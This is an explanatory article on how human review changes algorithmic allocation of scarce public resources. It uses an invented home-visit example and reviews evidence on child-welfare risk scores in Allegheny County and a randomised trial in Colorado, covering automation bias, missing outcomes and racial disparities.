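# How human oversight changes the algorithmic allocation of healthcare and social resources

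## What human oversight of an allocation algorithm is, and how its effect is measured

An allocation algorithm is a formula or statistical model that scores or ranks people to decide who gets a limited resource. Hospitals use such algorithms to choose which patients to offer extra care, transplant systems to order their waiting lists, insurers to judge claims, and welfare agencies to allocate housing and cash and to choose whom to investigate. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person monitor, correct or stop the algorithm's decisions. The European Union's AI Act, among other laws, requires it for high-risk systems.

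Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, reviewed the literature behind the European rules and found three reasons for wanting human oversight: a person can catch bias and error, be liable where a machine cannot, and bring empathy to the case. The liability argument could hold even if the reviewer never improved a decision, since a court can hold whoever signed the decision responsible whether or not they read the file. The other two reasons are claims about who gets the resource, which can be tested.

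### From a prediction to a list of names

In an invented example, a city health department can send nurses to visit 100 chronically ill people at home for a year, and 1,000 people apply. The department first chooses a target, which is the outcome to predict. Here the target is whether an applicant will have an emergency hospital admission within the year if no nurse visits. A model fitted to old patient records uses each applicant's age, diagnoses and past admissions to estimate the probability of that admission, and this estimate is the applicant's score. Software ranks the applicants from highest score to lowest, and the department sends nurses to the first 100. The hundredth score is the cutoff.

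In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write the allocation rule as "select if R(X) > t", where X is the recorded facts about a person, R(X) is the predicted risk and t is the threshold. The budget often determines the threshold. If there were money for 150 places instead of 100, fifty more applicants would count as "high risk" without any change in their health.

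The choice of what an algorithm predicts deserves more suspicion than how it ranks people. Agencies predict outcomes they already record, and health systems record bills, so they have often used predicted cost as a proxy for medical need. Old records also mix people who received help with people who did not. If nurses kept frail diabetics out of hospital in earlier years, the records will make frail diabetics look fairly safe, and a model trained on those records will rank similar patients too low.

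Even a perfect prediction of risk would not settle who should get a place, because places can go to the people who would fare worst without the resource (allocation by need) or to those whose prospects it would improve most (allocation by expected benefit). Y(0) is a person's outcome without visits and Y(1) is the outcome with them, each equal to 1 if the person has an emergency admission and 0 otherwise. Need is then the expected value of Y(0), and benefit is the expected value of Y(0) − Y(1). If visits would cut one applicant's risk from 80% to 75% and another's from 40% to 10%, the first applicant ranks higher by need, but the second ranks higher by benefit because their risk would fall by 30 percentage points rather than 5.

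Liu and colleagues see a case for allocating by need and for allocating by benefit. Helping the worst-off fits common ideas of desert and vulnerability, but it can prevent much less harm than allocating by benefit. How much less depends on whether the people at highest risk are also those the service helps. They want agencies to make the choice openly. The choice also affects how to judge a reviewer. A nurse who moves the second applicant above the first may be allocating by benefit where the department allocates by need, rather than correcting an error in the score.

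### Where a person can stand

The default is the decision that stands unless a person changes it. An override is a person's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation or default. Human review is oversight in which a person examines an individual case, either before the decision takes effect or on appeal. The home-visit programme could use a person in any of five positions.

| Position | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
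|---|---|---|
| Deciding with the score in view | Reads the file and the score, then chooses | Nobody gets a decision |
| Approving a default | Signs or amends the algorithm's list | The list waits, or takes effect at a deadline |
| Reviewing flagged cases | Examines the cases that a rule picks out, such as those near the cutoff | The algorithm's decision stands |
| Hearing appeals | Re-examines refusals that applicants contest | The refusal stands |
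| Monitoring totals | Checks error rates and group differences over weeks or months | Individual decisions stand, and so does any fault in the model |

The scheme in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) relies mostly on the last column. It calls a person a "gate" if no decision can be made without that person's contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by itself and the person can redirect it. A compulsory signature is a gate, however routine it becomes, while a right to veto within three days is a switch. The two may feel alike to the official, but when she is ill, every applicant has to wait if she is a gate, and every decision goes through if she is a switch.

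Baum and Laux use the legal term "human oversight" only for the switch, and only where the person is prepared and able to intervene. The wider definition above includes both. Their scheme separates correcting a decision before it takes effect from adjusting the system for future cases. Appeals do not quite fit this scheme, because an appeal comes after the decision but still changes it for the individual.

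Each position has a weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Watching for exceptions depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing totals works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. But some faults show up only in totals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives fairness between groups as an example of what to monitor across many decisions. An official who reads one file at a time could approve a hundred defensible refusals without noticing that most of them went to people in one neighbourhood.

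Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, argue for having people review decisions mainly on appeal. Appeals use scarce expertise on few cases, and applicants who appeal bring facts that nobody thought to record. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that confident and well-resourced people may appeal more, whatever the merits of their cases, and suggest free "appeal assistants", modelled on legal aid. They also concede that little direct evidence compares human review at different stages.

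Any of these arrangements can be nominal, meaning that a person approves nearly everything without examining it independently. Corrêa and colleagues cite guidance from European data-protection authorities that contrasts a "token gesture" with review by someone who has the authority and competence to change a decision. Too little authority, time or training can make review nominal. A low override rate alone does not prove that review is nominal, because a careful reviewer of a good algorithm would also change few decisions.

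### What twenty swaps can do

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants are in serious need, in the sense that they will have an emergency admission unless a nurse visits. The algorithm's top 100 contains 60 of them. The other 40 are somewhere among the 900 people below the cutoff. A reviewer may now override the list, but the number of places is fixed, so each person she adds must replace someone. If she makes m such swaps, then

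change in needy people served = m × (share in need among those added − share in need among those removed).

If she makes 20 swaps at random, the programme serves about 49 needy people instead of 60. Of the people on the list, 60% are in need, compared with 40 in 900, or about 4.4%, of those off it, so the change is 20 × (0.044 − 0.60), or about −11. Random swaps do a lot of damage to the list even though the algorithm is mediocre and misses two in every five needy people.

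Suppose the reviewer makes 20 swaps with good information, so that half of the people she adds are in need but only a fifth of those she removes are. The number of people in need whom the programme serves rises by 20 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 6, from 60 to 66, even though ten of the people she added did not need the visits and four of those she removed did. Review helps if the people she adds are more likely to be in need than those she removes. This is hard to achieve when 60% of the list is already correct, and she can do it only if she knows something that the score leaves out and uses it well.

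A reviewer may know of a "broken-leg cue", a term Cohen and colleagues borrow from psychology for a fact so rare that no statistical model includes it, but so informative that it should decide the case. In the original example, a model predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. In the home-visit programme, the fact might be that an applicant's daughter, who gave him his insulin, moved abroad last week. Discretion is a decision-maker's authority to weigh such circumstances, which the rule or score leaves out.

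Empathy, meaning concern for a particular person that comes from imagining that person's situation, may be how such facts come to light. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing pupil and learns of a learning disability or trouble at home. But the formula also includes impartiality, which means giving equal weight to everyone with a claim, including people the decision-maker never meets. In a programme with a fixed number of places, each person added displaces one of those people. A reviewer who has spoken to the man with the insulin can picture him vividly, but probably has no picture of the person who would lose the place.

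Reviewers do not always use the information they have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and acting on incorrect advice. In the swap formula, automation bias keeps m too small, and the reviewer leaves the insulin case where the algorithm put it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) discusses the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people follow the advice too little. An averse reviewer makes many swaps on weak evidence, which brings the result closer to the random case.

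Selective adherence is a separate fault, which *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* defines as adopting algorithmic advice when it matches stereotypes. A reviewer who believes that one group exaggerates its symptoms will accept a low score for an applicant from that group without question, but take a second look at the same score for anyone else. She may override the algorithm as often as a fair colleague does, but for different people, so the number of swaps need not reveal the fault.

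### Three arrangements and a missing outcome

Measuring whether review helps requires comparing three arrangements: human alone (a person decides without the score), algorithm alone (the ranking takes effect unchanged) and human with algorithm (a person decides or reviews with the score available). Even in the first arrangement, people rarely have free judgement. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an agency would do without a model, which is often to follow a hand-made system of priority categories.

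The swap example assumed that we know who was in need, which no agency ever does. The department sees what happens to each applicant only under the decision it made. If it refuses a man nurse visits and he goes to hospital, it learns that he needed them. If it sends a nurse and he stays well, it can't tell from his record whether the visits helped or he would have stayed well without them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

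Outcomes can be missing on either side of the cutoff. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that in child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for cases that officials screened in, meaning that they selected the report for investigation. Statistical adjustment for recorded facts does not fully solve this problem because, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, the person who made the decision may have seen things that the records omit. This private information is the reason for having a reviewer, but it also distorts the comparison between the people she accepted and those she refused.

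A randomised trial can solve part of this problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a method for this and applied it to judges' bail decisions in Wisconsin, where interim data showed no gain in accuracy from the score. To use the method for home visits, the department would split 2,000 applicants at random into two pools of 1,000, with 100 places each, and show the reviewers the scores in one pool only. Suppose that 50 of the 900 refused applicants go to hospital in the pool without scores, and 40 of the 900 in the pool with them. Random assignment gives both pools the same number of needy people on average, so the department can infer that reviewers who saw the scores served ten more of them, without knowing how many there were in total.

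The result assumes that the score affects applicants only through the decision. This fails if, for example, a reviewer tells a man his alarming score and frightens him into seeing a doctor. The result also assumes that one case does not affect another. Ben-Michael and colleagues make this assumption for bail, where a judge can release any number of people. When places are scarce, it fails if both halves of the trial draw on the same pool, because a place given to someone in one half is no longer available to the other. The invented trial therefore has two separate pools. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method also judges decisions by Y(0) alone, so a department can use it to learn whether scores help reviewers find people in need, but not whether the visits helped those people.

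The effect of the algorithm alone is harder to measure. A person usually makes the final decision, as a legal requirement or a precaution, so there is usually no group of applicants for whom the unreviewed ranking decided the outcome, and researchers have to estimate what it would have done. In the example of the 20 informed swaps, the people whom the reviewer removed got no visits, and the department can see that four of them went to hospital. The people whom she added did get visits, and without them anything from none to all 20 might have gone to hospital. Her swaps therefore changed the number of needy people served by somewhere between −4 and +16. The true figure is +6, but the department cannot tell from these records even whether she did good or harm.

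Ben-Michael and colleagues derive bounds of this kind in general form. The bounds tighten as the reviewer and algorithm agree more, because the outcome of the algorithm's decision is unobserved only when they disagree. A single estimate of how an unreviewed algorithm would have performed requires either running it on real people or adding an assumption, which is worth identifying.

### Measuring fairness between groups

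Four measures recur in studies of these systems. A disparity is a difference between groups in how often they are selected. An unwarranted disparity is one that remains among people with the same underlying need or risk. The other two measures are error rates. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the bail paper, define the false negative rate as the share of wrong decisions among people who would have had the bad outcome, and the false positive rate as the share among people who would not. For the home visits, a false negative is a person who needed a nurse but didn't get one, and a false positive is a person who got a nurse but would have been fine without one. Suppose the 1,000 applicants belong to two groups of equal size, and nobody has yet reviewed the algorithm's list.

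| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| In serious need | 60 | 40 |
| Given a place | 66 (13.2%) | 34 (6.8%) |
| Needy people given a place | 42 | 18 |
| False negative rate | 18 of 60 (30%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| False positive rate | 24 of 440 (5.5%) | 16 of 460 (3.5%) |

The disparity is 6.4 percentage points. Some of it reflects need, because group A has more people in need. But a needy person in group A has a 70% chance of a place and an equally needy person in group B has a 45% chance, and that 25-point gap is unwarranted.

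The department can calculate the disparity from its own list. The other three figures depend on what would have happened to people without visits, so the missing outcome is a problem for them too. They also require an accurate measure of need. If the records undercount illness in group B, for example because its members see doctors less often, an unwarranted gap will look warranted. Which error hurts people depends on the resource. A needless nurse visit wastes money, while a needless child-protection investigation can harm a family.

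Review can increase the number of needy people served and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose the ten needy people the informed reviewer adds all come from group A and the four she removes all come from group B. The programme then serves 66 needy people instead of 60, but it reaches 52 of the 60 in group A (87%) and only 14 of the 40 in group B (35%), so the gap grows from 25 points to 52. If the ten came from group B and the four from group A, the programme would still serve 66, but the rates would be 63% for group A and 70% for group B. A department that counted only needy people served would rate the reviewer the same in both cases.

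## A child-risk score and the call screeners of Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, takes telephone reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, its call screeners have used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which reports to investigate. The decision differs from the home-visit example in two ways. Families do not apply to be investigated, and an investigation can harm them as well as help them. The county also has no fixed number of investigations to fill, so a supervisor who decides against investigating one family does not have to choose another.

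One team of researchers found that workers using the tool made decisions with smaller racial disparities than the algorithm's recommendations alone would have produced. Another team found that the algorithm reduced the disparities in workers' decisions. Both can be right, because the first compared workers using the tool with the algorithm alone, and the second compared them with workers who didn't have the tool.

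### The score and the default

State law requires the county to investigate every report, or referral, that alleges abuse. Screeners have a choice only about the other referrals, which mostly concern neglect and make up 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The county screened in 44% of these for investigation between 2010 and 2019. The screener takes the call, looks up the household in county records, runs the tool and passes a recommendation to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

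For each child in the household, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. Its inputs include earlier referrals, birth records, and contact with the courts, the jail and other county services. Race is not an input, though screeners can often see it in the records. The tool turns each probability into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 and shows the screener only the highest score in the household.

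If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, unless a supervisor approves screening the referral out. A low-risk protocol recommends against investigating some low-scoring households without young children, but a screener can override it without approval. For all other referrals, the screener sees a number and there is no default decision.

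Supervisors do use their power to override the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that the tool flagged 29% of children in discretionary referrals for mandatory investigation in its first two years, and that supervisors screened out 21% of the children it flagged. That is often enough to make their review more than a formality, but the rate alone does not show whether they overrode the right decisions.

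The county has changed the tool several times. The first version had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the screener saw the higher of the two scores. In November 2018 the county dropped that model, after the designers had come to doubt that repeat reports were a good target to predict. It also stopped using public-assistance records, added birth records and introduced the low-risk protocol. A third version followed in July 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, call it the most recent version and describe in the present tense how screeners use it, which suggests that the tool is still in use. But their data stop in September 2019, and the other studies of the tool's effects also rely on decisions from before 2020.

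### When the screen showed the wrong score

Until February 2019 the tool sometimes displayed a wrong score because the software miscalculated some inputs, often entering a zero where the true value was higher (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct information in the databases.

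*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the fault to test for automation bias. Because the county could recalculate each referral's correct score, the paper compares referrals that showed the same score on screen but had different true scores. Screeners who simply obeyed the display would be equally likely to investigate a referral showing a 9 whether its true score was 9 or 15. The screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even though the tool's introduction had brought their decisions closer to the scores overall.

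Cheng and Chouldechova later measured the size of this correction in 14,475 referrals. They compared referrals with the same displayed score, adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. Screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score understated the risk than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely when it overstated the risk. The difference may be because screeners cared more about not missing an endangered child, or because an inflated score is harder to spot.

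This is good evidence against the idea that people follow a score blindly, but the fault was fairly easy to overcome. The displayed score was on average only about a point too low, and the screeners could see the records that the software had misread, so they were restoring information the score should have contained. They would have had a harder time if the records themselves had been wrong or biased, because the score would then have matched the records. Cheng and Chouldechova also had no good measure of actual maltreatment, so they could not say whether the corrections led to better decisions.

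They examined whether experience matters, using 28,736 referrals handled by 76 screeners between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven screeners were "senior", with at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. Sixteen were "junior", with at least 300 referrals, all after the tool arrived. The other 49 were temporary staff.

Senior screeners investigated more families at almost every score. At a typical score of 13, the estimates imply that a junior screener was about 6 percentage points less likely to investigate than a senior colleague with a similar case. Junior screeners' decisions also followed the score more closely. Each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a 1.1-percentage-point rise in their chance of investigating, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners. That difference is small. Supervisors also said that they sometimes gave experienced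 staff the more complex cases, which could explain some of the gap in investigation rates.

Still, it raises the possibility that oversight could weaken in any agency with high staff turnover, as screeners who learned to judge referrals without a score are replaced by people who have only worked with one. Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that junior screeners were worse at compensating for the faulty scores, so the data do not show that oversight had weakened by 2019.

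### Workers against the algorithm alone

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had removed the workers from screening decisions. They took the discretionary referrals from August 2016 to May 2018, with 26,123 entries for Black children and 21,623 for white children (a child reported twice counts twice). They then applied a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else.

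The rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who had access to the tool, screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The gap narrowed mostly because workers screened in about 2,400 fewer Black children than the rule would have. They also screened in about 400 more white children.

The cutoff of 15 is debatable because it gives the second-largest gap of the cutoffs Cheng and colleagues tried between 10 and 20. They had reasons to use it, since the tool's display marks scores of 15 and above as high risk, and the rule would have selected roughly as many children for investigation as the workers did. The workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cutoff.

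In April 2022 the county sent the researchers an updated dataset with new instructions for preparing it. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran every calculation and found that the main result held. Some minor results changed, including one about screen-in rates before and after the county introduced the tool, so the original paper's before-and-after figures are less reliable than its comparison with the algorithm alone.

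To find out how workers had narrowed the gap, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Many workers thought the tool overestimated the risk for families with long histories in public systems and underestimated it for families who used private doctors and therapists. In one case, a judge had told the county to investigate the family of a child who was already in custody. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times and scored 20. The child's being in custody was close to a textbook broken-leg cue, and the screener wanted to screen the referral out because there was no use in investigating a home where the child no longer lived.

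Workers also corrected scores upwards. In one case, a mother of four had a score of 11, which the screener considered low. The screener still recommended an investigation because the referral combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy report and serious dental problems. One or two of these facts alone would not have been enough.

The workers disagreed about whether to consider race. Seven said they did not base decisions on it, and one supervisor claimed to have no idea what race people were. Five screeners said they did consider it, to allow for biased reporting. One thought that many reports about Black families were "bogus". If the screeners who considered race were right about the reporters, they were removing an unwarranted disparity that more accurate modelling would not fix, because the bias was already in the records. But their judgement about which reports to discount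 is also unchecked, and in an office with different beliefs the same freedom could produce selective adherence.

The interviews may not reliably explain the workers' decisions, because they took place three to five years later, after the county had changed the model. Cheng and colleagues also showed workers statistics on the racial gap before asking how they ensured fairness, which may have encouraged flattering explanations. The case observations are more convincing than the workers' general accounts of themselves.

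### Workers before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not. They studied 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, and tested whether the gap in screen-in rates between referrals with at least one Black child and those with only white children changed when the county introduced the tool. They excluded the few referrals that fit neither group. This difference-in-differences design cancels out general changes in how many families the county investigates, since those would affect both groups. The estimate is valid if the gap would have stayed the same without the tool.

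Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among referrals with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points and fell by 3.1, or about half. The effect was largest for scores of 18 to 20, where the gap shrank by 6 points, or 65%. The high-risk protocol makes investigation the default for most of these referrals.

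The racial gap in home removals also narrowed. Rittenhouse and colleagues could use abuse allegations as a control group here, because the county investigates all of them whatever their score. Relative to that group, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to roughly no effect. A simpler comparison over the full ten years gives a similar and much more precise estimate, a reduction of 1.9 points, but it has no control group.

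The error figures suggest that screeners did not narrow the gap by ignoring endangered Black children. The share of all referrals that the county screened out but that had a child in foster care within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. The share of all referrals that it investigated without substantiating any allegation fell by 18% for both groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool narrowed the gap partly by sending investigators more of the high-risk white families whom screeners had previously passed over.

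The gains had limits. The share of high-risk referrals that the county investigated without then removing the child rose for both races. The overall screening gap fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then widened again, although the gap among high-risk referrals stayed narrower. An unwarranted disparity of an estimated 6 or 7 points remained, down from 9 or 10.

Cheng and Chouldechova found a more favourable result for the period after the software fix in 2019. Referrals on Black children were 5.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those on white children with the same score, but this difference almost disappeared after they adjusted for the details of the referral. They used a much finer list of allegations, which may explain why their result is more favourable. The finer list could also hide some bias, if reporters describe the same behaviour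 differently in Black and white families.

### Why both findings can hold

The two main results fit together once they are set against the three arrangements from the home-visit example.

| Arrangement | Black-white gap in Cheng and colleagues | Black-white gap in Rittenhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone (before the tool) | 11.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Human with algorithm | 9 points | 7.6 points |
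| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 20 points | Not estimated |

Cheng and colleagues counted children over about three years, and Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals over almost ten, so the columns should not match exactly. But even in the first column, the gap is smaller for workers with the tool than for workers before the tool or for the algorithm alone.

An invented example shows how workers can become more even-handed by consulting an algorithm that is less even-handed than they were. Suppose the county receives 100 referrals on Black families and 100 on white families, and that 60 of the Black families and 40 of the white families have high risk scores. If the algorithm alone decided, the county would investigate every high-scoring family and no others, producing a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers without the tool investigate 70% of the high-scoring Black families, 55%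 of the high-scoring white families, and 30% of everyone else. They therefore investigate 54 Black families and 40 white families, a gap of 14 points.

Now the county introduces a default for high scores, and supervisors override it equally often for both groups, so 75% of high-risk families in each group are investigated. Decisions about the other families stay the same. The county investigates 57 Black families and 48 white families, and the gap falls to 9 points. The default stopped workers from treating Black and white families with the same high scores differently. Because workers still had discretion, investigations did not fully reproduce the racial difference in scores.

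The mechanism may have been different. Cheng and colleagues point out that the county introduced the tool everywhere at once, without randomisation, and that other policies changed around the same time. Workers might have narrowed the gap on their own. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly answer this, because the effect was largest among high-risk referrals, where the new default applied, and a competing explanation would have to account for that. The pattern fits an effect of the default better than an effect of information, so the effect may not carry over to tools that only display a score, like the one in a randomised trial in Colorado.

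### What counts as a correct decision

The algorithm seems to be more accurate than the workers. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the algorithm alone was correct 51.0% of the time and the workers 46.5%, although the algorithm's accuracy differed more between the races (by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the workers).

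These numbers are weak evidence. The scores for two crude policies, investigating everyone and investigating no one, add up to 100% on this measure, so one of them must score at least 50%. The workers scored lower than that, which reflects the measure more than the workers' performance. The measure counts a needless investigation and a missed case of abuse as equally bad, which hardly anyone in child protection believes. It also has the missing-outcome problem, because the algorithm is scored on what happened after the workers' decisions.

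Workers were also looking for immediate dangers. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether a child was alone at home, or whether a parent was under the influence of drugs, which had little to do with whether a child would be removed two years later. One supervisor gave the example of a family reported first because the mother smoked near a newborn and again because she beat a ten-year-old. The second report does not show that screening out the first was a mistake. The county designed the tool to draw workers' attention to longer-term risk, so some of this mismatch is deliberate, but it means that when a worker disagrees with the score, neither is necessarily wrong.

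A deeper problem with using removal to measure harm is that the agency and the courts decide when it happens. As one screener told Cheng and colleagues, investigating a family raises the chance of removal, since only the agency can remove a child. If officials remove Black children too readily, a model trained on removals will rate Black families as riskier, and an evaluation that uses removals will then confirm the rating. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that removal decisions may contain bias. They argue that a before-and-after comparison is still informative because the tool is unlikely to have changed that bias, partly because investigators never see the score. This is a reasonable defence of the change they measured, but it gives weaker support to any estimate of the level of unwarranted disparity at a given time. Evidence from outside the agency would help more. Cheng and colleagues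 cite one such study, by a team that included a designer of the tool, which found that children with higher scores had more hospital stays for injuries.

The hypothetical rule in Cheng and colleagues' study is a different kind of weakness. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to run without people. They are right that it doesn't describe what the county did, but it is still useful for judging oversight because it estimates what would happen if supervisors followed the score without examining cases.

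Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who wrote the 2026 paper with a third researcher, built the tool under contract to the county and disclose that they still work with the county on other projects. Chouldechova, who worked on both studies of the faulty scores, had earlier written with Vaithianathan about the tool's development. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and other researchers can ask the county for the data. An evaluation that the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince in 2019 also found a smaller racial gap in screening. But according to Cheng and colleagues, it found that the tool may have worsened racial disparities in accuracy, which is less favorable to the tool than the 2026 result.

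### The civil-liberties critique

In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians, published an audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*. They argued that the tool's designers had presented policy choices as technical ones. They objected particularly to inputs that record whether someone has ever been in jail or used behavioural health services. A family cannot erase this history however much its circumstances improve, and the health records may count against parents with disabilities.

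The county had already answered a related criticism from Virginia Eubanks, who argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool treated poverty as a sign of danger. As Cheng and colleagues report, the county replied that the tool never makes decisions by itself and that, given its accuracy, it might be unethical not to use it. The county also said that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. Poverty could still raise a family's score, however, because poorer families may also have more of the jail and mental-health records that the model uses.

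It is true that a person always decides, and the override figures show that this was more than a formality. Human review is least reassuring for families under the high-risk protocol, where the default changed people's decisions. It also does little about design choices that affect every case, such as using the highest score in the household. If each child had an independent 10% chance of scoring above 17, a household with one child would trigger the protocol 10% of the time and a household with three children 27% of the time. Siblings share much of their family history, so the true difference is smaller, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals involving Black children tend to involve more children. A supervisor can override the result for one large family, but she sees a single score for the household and cannot tell from it how much the number of children contributed.

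## A randomised trial of a child-risk score in Colorado

Allegheny County gave all its screeners the tool at once, so researchers had to compare the years before with the years after. A trial in a large Colorado county allowed a cleaner comparison. From November 2020 to March 2022, staff there saw a similar score for some families, chosen at random, and not for others. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, followed 4,681 children from the trial. Where staff could see the score, children later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment. The result is promising but statistically fragile. Grimon and Mills also estimated how the children would have fared if the county had followed the score alone, but they claim more about this in their abstract than the test supports.

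### How the trial worked

Three or four teams meet every weekday morning to decide which new reports of maltreatment to investigate. Each team has about five members, including at least one supervisor. One worker looks up the family's records while another types notes, and the team discusses the report until everyone agrees. The teams investigate about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally.

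When a household was first reported during the trial, software randomly assigned it to the score group or the control group. It was meant to stay in that group if someone reported it again, which mattered because the average child appeared in 2.2 reports. In both groups, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the report in the tool. For the score group, the tool showed a score for each child, with the household's highest score displayed most prominently. For the control group, it showed no score, and the team discussed the report as usual.

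Like the Allegheny model, this one scores children from 1 to 20 by their risk of removal from home. A child who scores 1 has a chance of removal below 0.5% within two years, compared with 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model ranks a child who later entered foster care above one who did not about 76% of the time.

Most of the score's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. The score does not use the current allegation, because the text of new reports does not reach the state's servers. Workers could look up nearly all the data it is based on, so it gave them a summary of the family's history but few new facts. The county trained them not to decide by the score alone. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. A new report about a child with a long history and a high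 score should not be investigated if the allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

Teams didn't have to use the tool and faced no consequences for ignoring it. They still wrote down a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. Grimon and Mills compare the two groups whether or not the team looked at the score, so their figures measure the effect of offering it.

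### Fewer hospital visits

The studies in Allegheny had to rely mostly on the agency's own decisions, such as removals, as a sign of harm. The Colorado trial used statewide hospital records, so its measure of harm was not based on child-protection workers' decisions. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of visit: urgent admissions, injuries, emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, exposure to drugs, deliberate injuries, and visits that a doctor coded as maltreatment. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index". They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

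The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group (p = 0.046), with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.10 to almost no change. Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, so the effect is about a ninth of that gap. Injury admissions fell by 21%, but this was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

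The apparent improvement in the children's safety is probably not due to parents avoiding hospitals for fear of another report. Total hospital visits barely changed, and neither did low-priority visits.

The benefit was concentrated among the children who suffered most. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60% (p = 0.004), or about 20 fewer children. Grimon and Mills had not registered this test in advance. They argue from it that the tool paid for itself. Preventing 20 cases of maltreatment at a public cost of $62,500 each would save $1.25 million, while building the tool and running it for two years cost about $280,000. This calculation treats every child who stayed out of the worst 1% as a case of maltreatment prevented, which is a strong inference to draw from hospital visits.

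Grimon and Mills had registered the kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them. Most other ways of combining them give p-values close to 0.05, though counting each visit once gives 0.10. The randomisation also had faults. The software overwrote the original assignment of 238 children, whom they excluded, and later moved 80 others from the control group to the score group. In a deliberately extreme check, they assumed that the children who changed groups had no relevant hospital visits, and the effect shrank to 0.041 (p = 0.10).

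None of this overturns the main result, but a small change could make it statistically insignificant. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported larger effects among the 3,431 children with the longest follow-up, for whom the index fell by 0.061 standard deviations and injuries fell by 29%. In the February 2026 version, they give priority to the full sample because they had not registered that restriction. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the tool's developers, but the developers ran the randomisation and supplied the scores, and the trial belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

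### Differences between groups

In the control group, average harm was higher for girls and for Black, Hispanic and low-income children than for other children. The estimates suggest that the score narrowed all four gaps by more than half.

| Group compared with other children | Children in the group | Estimated fall in the harm gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 816 | 82% | 0.16 |
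| Girls | 2,452 | 80% | 0.10 |
| Families receiving food aid | 2,977 | 55% | 0.17 |

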